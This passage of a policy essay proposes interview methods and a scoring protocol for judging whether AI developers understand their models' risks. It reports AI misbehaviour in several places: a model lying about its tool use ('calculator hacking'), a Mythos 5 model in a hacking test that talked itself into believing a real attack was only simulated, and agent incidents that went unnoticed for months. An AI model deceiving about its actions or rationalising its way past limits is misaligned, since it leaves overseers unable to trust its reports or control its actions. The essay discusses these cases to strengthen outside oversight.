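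The Commission has the strongest powers of the three. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million. If the Commission asked about all of a developer's agents, answering accurately about coding agents but leaving out the others would be riskier than doing the same on a voluntary survey.

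The Commission's AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with the developer, including about internal testing and safeguards, before it demands information or access. This could work much like a technical interview if the officials know enough to ask good follow-up questions. But the Act does not require the engineers who ran the tests to take part, so a company could send its lawyers. EU law goes further for large online platforms, allowing the Commission to inspect their offices and ask staff to explain what it finds there.

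California's law relies more on what developers choose to write. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption seems fair, though it means the law mostly deters lying and does little about a developer that sincerely misunderstands its own model. The attorney general can also subpoena witnesses under general investigative powers. Investigators usually do this when they already suspect a violation, whereas a bank examiner asks questions to find out whether there is one.

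New York's law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee AI developers. The department also examines the state's banks, so it already employs people who question executives and compare their answers with the records, but the law does not require it to send them to AI developers.

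## Which questions would separate understanding from performance?

The questions that worked in factories were open questions with follow-ups and a scoring grid, but they were about familiar routines such as tracking production. Five other kinds of question seem more likely to show whether an AI developer understands its own risks. Cedar, the invented developer that runs a copied filter without knowing what it misses, would struggle with all five.

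### Forecast a result before anyone knows it

A compliance writer can describe a test perfectly without having any idea how the next model will do on it. The best evidence that forecasts reveal something about an organisation comes from British firms. *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025) used two government surveys, sent out in 2017 and 2020, with usable answers from 20,169 firms. Each firm answered 12 questions about its management and forecast both its own turnover and British GDP growth.

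Firms' forecasts of their own turnover growth were wrong by 17.4 percentage points on average. The error was 3.5 points smaller at firms at the 90th percentile of the management ranking than at firms at the 10th. Adjusting for differences such as size, age and how much turnover usually fluctuates widened the gap to 4.3 points. For GDP forecasts, the average error was 5.9 points and the adjusted gap was only 0.14 points.

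Better-managed firms also seemed to know that they were better forecasters, at least about their own business. After adjustment, the range they gave for their future turnover was about 6% narrower by the same comparison, but the difference in confidence about GDP was no longer statistically significant.

One firm's forecasts are still weak evidence about that firm. The management score and the survey year together explained only about 1% of the variation in turnover errors. Better-managed firms may also have forecast more accurately partly by luck, because they were more optimistic in years when the typical firm was too pessimistic. Bloom and colleagues also say they can't separate cause from effect.

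The GDP question was useful because every firm was predicting the same thing. A firm with steady customers can predict its own turnover without much skill, just as an AI developer can easily predict the results of a model that barely differs from the last one. The 2021 version of *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* could also compare the firms with professional forecasters, who were somewhat less pessimistic. An assessor could likewise ask all developers a few of the same questions, such as how a rival's next model will score on a public test.

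To grade the answers, an assessor can use the Brier score, one of the measures that *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses for AI forecasters. For each prediction, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction came true, 0 if it didn't) and square it. The score is the average, and lower is better. Suppose that eight of ten predictions come true:

| Forecaster | Probability given to the 8 that came true | Probability given to the 2 that did not | Brier score |
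|---|---|---|---|
| Never commits | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Is overconfident | 99% | 99% | 0.196 |
| Knows how often it is right, but not when | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Can tell which predictions are doubtful | 95% | 30% | 0.02 |

Ten predictions are too few, however. If each has an 80% chance of coming true, then about 38% of the time someone who always says 99% will outscore someone who always says 80%. With 50 independent predictions, that falls to about 5%.

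### What happened when OpenAI published its forecasts

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in 20 ways, such as inventing facts or lying about its use of tools. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast.

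Across three releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in prohibited content, such as hateful replies. OpenAI's older method, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, got seven right. But the researchers applied their method to two of the releases after the fact. Only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4, the release whose outcomes they had not seen, and the method predicted all four correctly.

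The actual rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They also disclosed a copying error that had made their method look better than it was. An assessor should give OpenAI a lot of credit for making numerical predictions, publishing the misses and working out what caused them.

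The forecasts mostly concern everyday misbehaviour, though. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The ability to make such forecasts also depends partly on particular people. One of the paper's core contributors, Tomek Korbak, was among the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, so an assessor should ask who does this work now.

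A good forecasting question for a developer would be "What share of the tasks in the current version of your hacking test will your next model solve, with ten attempts each and web access, and how sure are you?" The question specifies the version of the test because scores depend on it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared two versions of METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, using the seven models with scores on both. Costa estimates that a tenfold gap between two models on the old version would be roughly 16-fold on the new one. Assessors will probably have to ask for the test conditions, since *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' published reports were weak on those conditions.

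A strong answer might be "We're 80% sure it will be between 35% and 50%. The last two models each gained about ten points. Anything above 60% would surprise us, and we'd keep the model away from our own staff until we understood why." A weak answer would be "We expect strong performance within our safety thresholds."

Developers could game the question by choosing easy predictions, secretly running the test beforehand, or making less effort to bring out the model's abilities so that the result matches the forecast. In OpenAI's study, the researchers updated their forecasts after the release of GPT-5.4. They say that nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes, but a less scrupulous company could look first and then revise its forecasts. The assessor should therefore write half of the questions, collect the answers before the model is finished, and accept no changes.

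It also helps to compare the developer's forecast with an outsider's. OpenAI found that outsiders could predict failure rates from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Those predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's private data. A developer that can't predict failures better than an outsider using public data has not shown much special knowledge of its model.

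Asking a chatbot for the answers may not help much yet. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) found that all 17 leading models it tested were worse than a purpose-built system at predicting which training data would make a model misbehave.

Developers should also get credit for admitting that they can't make a forecast. In a review of its compliance in 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its methods could not give confident predictions of the safety buffer in its policy. It had relied on rough predictions instead, and it changed the policy to reflect this. A good follow-up question is what Anthropic has done since then to improve its predictions.

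### Reconstruct a recent failure, with the records open

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging.

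If an assessor had asked in February whether the filters were on, Anthropic's staff could have said yes in good faith. The company's risk report that month did not consider these platforms.

Anthropic's August report contains most of what a good reconstruction needs. It gives the cause, the dates and the number of people involved, and explains how the company looked for harm. A model searched every message the contractors had sent and flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic then changed its rating of the risk in February from very low to low, and said it now thought other unknown problems of this kind were more likely. That last step is the best sign of understanding, because the company treated one failure as evidence about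 its other safeguards.

Another important question is how a company found out about an incident. In another incident, during a hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were simulated. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest of these incidents went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter concludes that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

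According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most of its internal use of AI agents and asked the organisations that test its models to commit to best practices. An assessor could check the monitoring by having an agent misbehave harmlessly and timing how long somebody takes to notice.

The assessor could ask, "Take us through this incident from your log. When did the first warning appear, who saw it, and where else could the same thing happen?" In a strong answer, staff open the records, admit which warnings they missed and name another system with the same weakness. "We identified the issue, acted swiftly and strengthened our processes" is a weak answer, because it would fit any incident.

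If the company can choose which failure to discuss, it will choose a harmless one. Anthropic's 2024 list of lapses included tests finished three days late, which reveals almost nothing. It also included tests that lacked some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, which is much more informative because such tests can make a dangerous model look safe. The assessor should pick the incident at random from the company's log. A developer could respond by keeping a very short log, so the assessor should also ask engineers on several teams what went wrong recently and check whether their examples are in it.

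### Say what would prove the safety argument wrong

If no test result could change a developer's conclusion that a model is safe, the conclusion isn't based on the tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that arguments that a model is safe often rely on. One is that a model that doesn't show a dangerous ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will see warning signs before the dangerous ability arrives. *Declare and Justify* (2024) adds that developers' plans implicitly assume there will be enough time to stop between the warning and the danger.

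A developer that understands its argument should be able to say what would disprove each premise. The first premise would be false if an outsider got the released model to do something it had failed to do in the company's tests. The second would be false if one model showed none of the warning signs and the next already had the dangerous ability.

Anthropic's staff survey about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher shows why it matters to check in advance whether the possible answers could support the conclusion. Anthropic used the survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. But METR explains in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the most reassuring answer available to the 16 employees was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. All 16 could have chosen it while thinking the chance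 was 40%, so even a unanimous result could not have supported Anthropic's conclusion. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people give any percentage. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

An assessor could ask, "Which result in the next six months would make you withdraw your claim that this model can't run unnoticed on your computers?" A strong answer names a test, a score and the person who would have to act on it. "We continually monitor emerging evidence" is a weak answer because it doesn't commit anyone to anything. Talking to the company's internal critics may also help. When Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a safety argument for Anthropic's models, they also released a review by two of their colleagues and one by METR.

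A developer can game the question by naming a result that will never happen, or by changing the threshold later. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the company said in its August report that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording reflects the danger better, and it may be right. But an assessor who saw only the current version would not know that the models might have crossed the old threshold, so assessors should keep dated copies of each answer.

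### Ask engineers, managers and executives separately

An engineer's knowledge of a danger protects people only if it reaches someone who can stop a release. Interviewing only the engineer or only the chief executive can't show whether it does.

There is little evidence on this question. Nobody seems to have compared engineers' and executives' answers at AI developers with later outcomes. The closest result is the one from Chinese factories, where scores were generally less informative when staff disagreed.

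An assessor who interviews only one person at a developer could miss disagreement inside the company. Anthropic recently gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages and had it review a draft of the August risk report. The review, which Anthropic published, revealed that the decision to raise the rating for misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions) "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

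The questions need neutral wording. METR noticed that Anthropic began its survey by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a danger in or out, and that a heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged staff towards reassuring answers.

For example, the assessor could ask everyone, "How likely is it that one of your agents did something serious this year that nobody noticed?" In a strong set of answers, the numbers differ somewhat and people can explain why. An executive might say, "I'd guess 5%. The monitoring team thinks it's nearer 20%, mainly because of the agents that run overnight, and we're paying for a second check on those." In a weak set, the executive says 1% and doesn't know that the engineers disagree, or six people give the same answer word for word.

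Companies could rehearse the answers, so the assessor should choose people from a staff list and interview them at the same time in different rooms. Employees may also repeat their boss's views because they are afraid to disagree. Disagreement between senior and junior staff is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is of understanding.

### Explain a decision that cost money or time

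Any company can say that it takes safety seriously, but delaying a product costs money. By Spence's logic, that cost alone shows only that the company could afford the delay. An assessor learns more from the reasoning behind the delay, particularly if someone wrote it down at the time.

Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several plausible reasons for this. The model might be specialised for internal tasks, or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might worry about speeding up its competitors. An outsider can't tell which reason mattered, or whether Anthropic gave up revenue for the sake of safety, and a company could easily describe a commercial decision as a safety decision afterwards.

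So the assessor should ask, "What did you last delay for safety reasons, what did it cost, and who argued against it?" Alder, the invented developer that understands its filter's limits, might reply, "We held back the web browser for five weeks because the filter didn't cover it. We lost a contract worth about $2 million, and the head of sales objected. Here are the minutes." A weak answer would be "Safety always comes first, and we often take extra time to get things right."

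A company could present an ordinary engineering delay as a sacrifice. An assessor can test for this by asking which safety measure the company rejected because it was too expensive. Every company has limited money, so one that can't give an example probably hasn't considered many measures or isn't being frank. The assessor should also judge costs relative to the company's size.

### A one-day protocol

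An assessor could ask all five kinds of question in one day. Nobody has tested the protocol proposed below on AI developers.

Two weeks beforehand, the developer sends a staff list, its incident log, its current safety argument and a list of the tests it plans to run in the next three months. The evening before, the assessors choose the incident and the people they want to see.

| Time | What happens |
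|---|---|
| 9:00 | Three engineers, working alone, give probabilities for 50 future results. The assessors wrote half of the questions |
| 10:30 | Staff reconstruct the chosen incident with the records open |
| 13:00 | Whoever is responsible for the safety argument says what would overturn it |
| 14:00 | In separate rooms, two engineers, two managers and two executives answer the same questions |
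| 15:30 | An executive explains a costly decision and a rejected safety measure |
| 16:15 | The assessors pick ten factual claims at random from the day's answers, and staff show the evidence for each |

Two people then score the recordings independently. At least one should not have attended, so that a charming host has less influence on the scores.

| | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
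| **Forecasts** | Worse than assuming no change | Better than assuming no change | Also better than an informed outsider's forecasts |
| **Past failure** | A general account that the records do not support | The records match the account, and the company fixed that one fault | Staff also explain why nobody noticed sooner, and have looked for the same fault elsewhere |
| **Safety argument** | No result would change it | Staff name a result, but nobody would have to act on it | Staff name a result, a date and the person who would act |
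| **Separate interviews** | People contradict each other on basic facts or recite the same phrases | People agree on the facts, but executives don't know what worries the engineers most | Executives can explain the engineers' main worry and what they have done about it |
| **Costly decision** | No example | The records confirm the cost but not the reason | Records from the time show the reason and the objections |

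If the scorers differ by two points or more on a question, a third person should score it. The assessors should publish the five scores separately, because excellent forecasts don't make up for executives who never hear about them. They can't give the forecasting score until the results come in, up to three months later.

The random check should discourage staff from making things up, but it won't catch every false claim. If they make 50 factual claims and five are false, checking ten at random gives a 69% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one is false, the chance is 20%.

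Assessors can publish the grid because the incident and the forecasts change every time. A developer that prepares by keeping better records and practising its forecasts will probably understand its models better. It could still learn to do well on these exercises and neglect other work, so assessors should change some of the questions each year.

### How to test the protocol

One trial would be to score several developers shortly before an outside audit reports, then check whether the scores predict what the auditors find. Some opportunities already exist. Apollo Research and Transluce are due to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports, though it had not done so by mid-August.

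The scorers would give their results to a third party so the auditors could not see them. They would also write down specific predictions, for example that the auditors would find more serious problems in a company's monitoring of agents than in its filters. Each company would also fill in an ordinary questionnaire. If the day of interviews predicted the auditors' findings no better than the questionnaire and the company's public documents, the interviews would not be worth the extra cost.

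The small number of developers is also a problem here. If five companies took part, the scores would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the auditors' ranking by luck, and a 1 in 24 chance of matching it with at most one neighbouring pair swapped. A less accurate ranking could easily be a coincidence.

A trial with people instead of companies could have a larger sample. Researchers could recruit 20 engineers who have run safety tests at a developer and 20 capable outsiders who get two weeks with that developer's documents and any AI tools they like. Scorers would grade anonymous transcripts of their answers about the incident and the safety argument, without knowing which group each came from. If 16 engineers and 4 outsiders passed, the likelihood ratio would be 4, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 9.9. This trial should come first, because there is no point in asking companies these questions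 if outsiders can pass as often as engineers.
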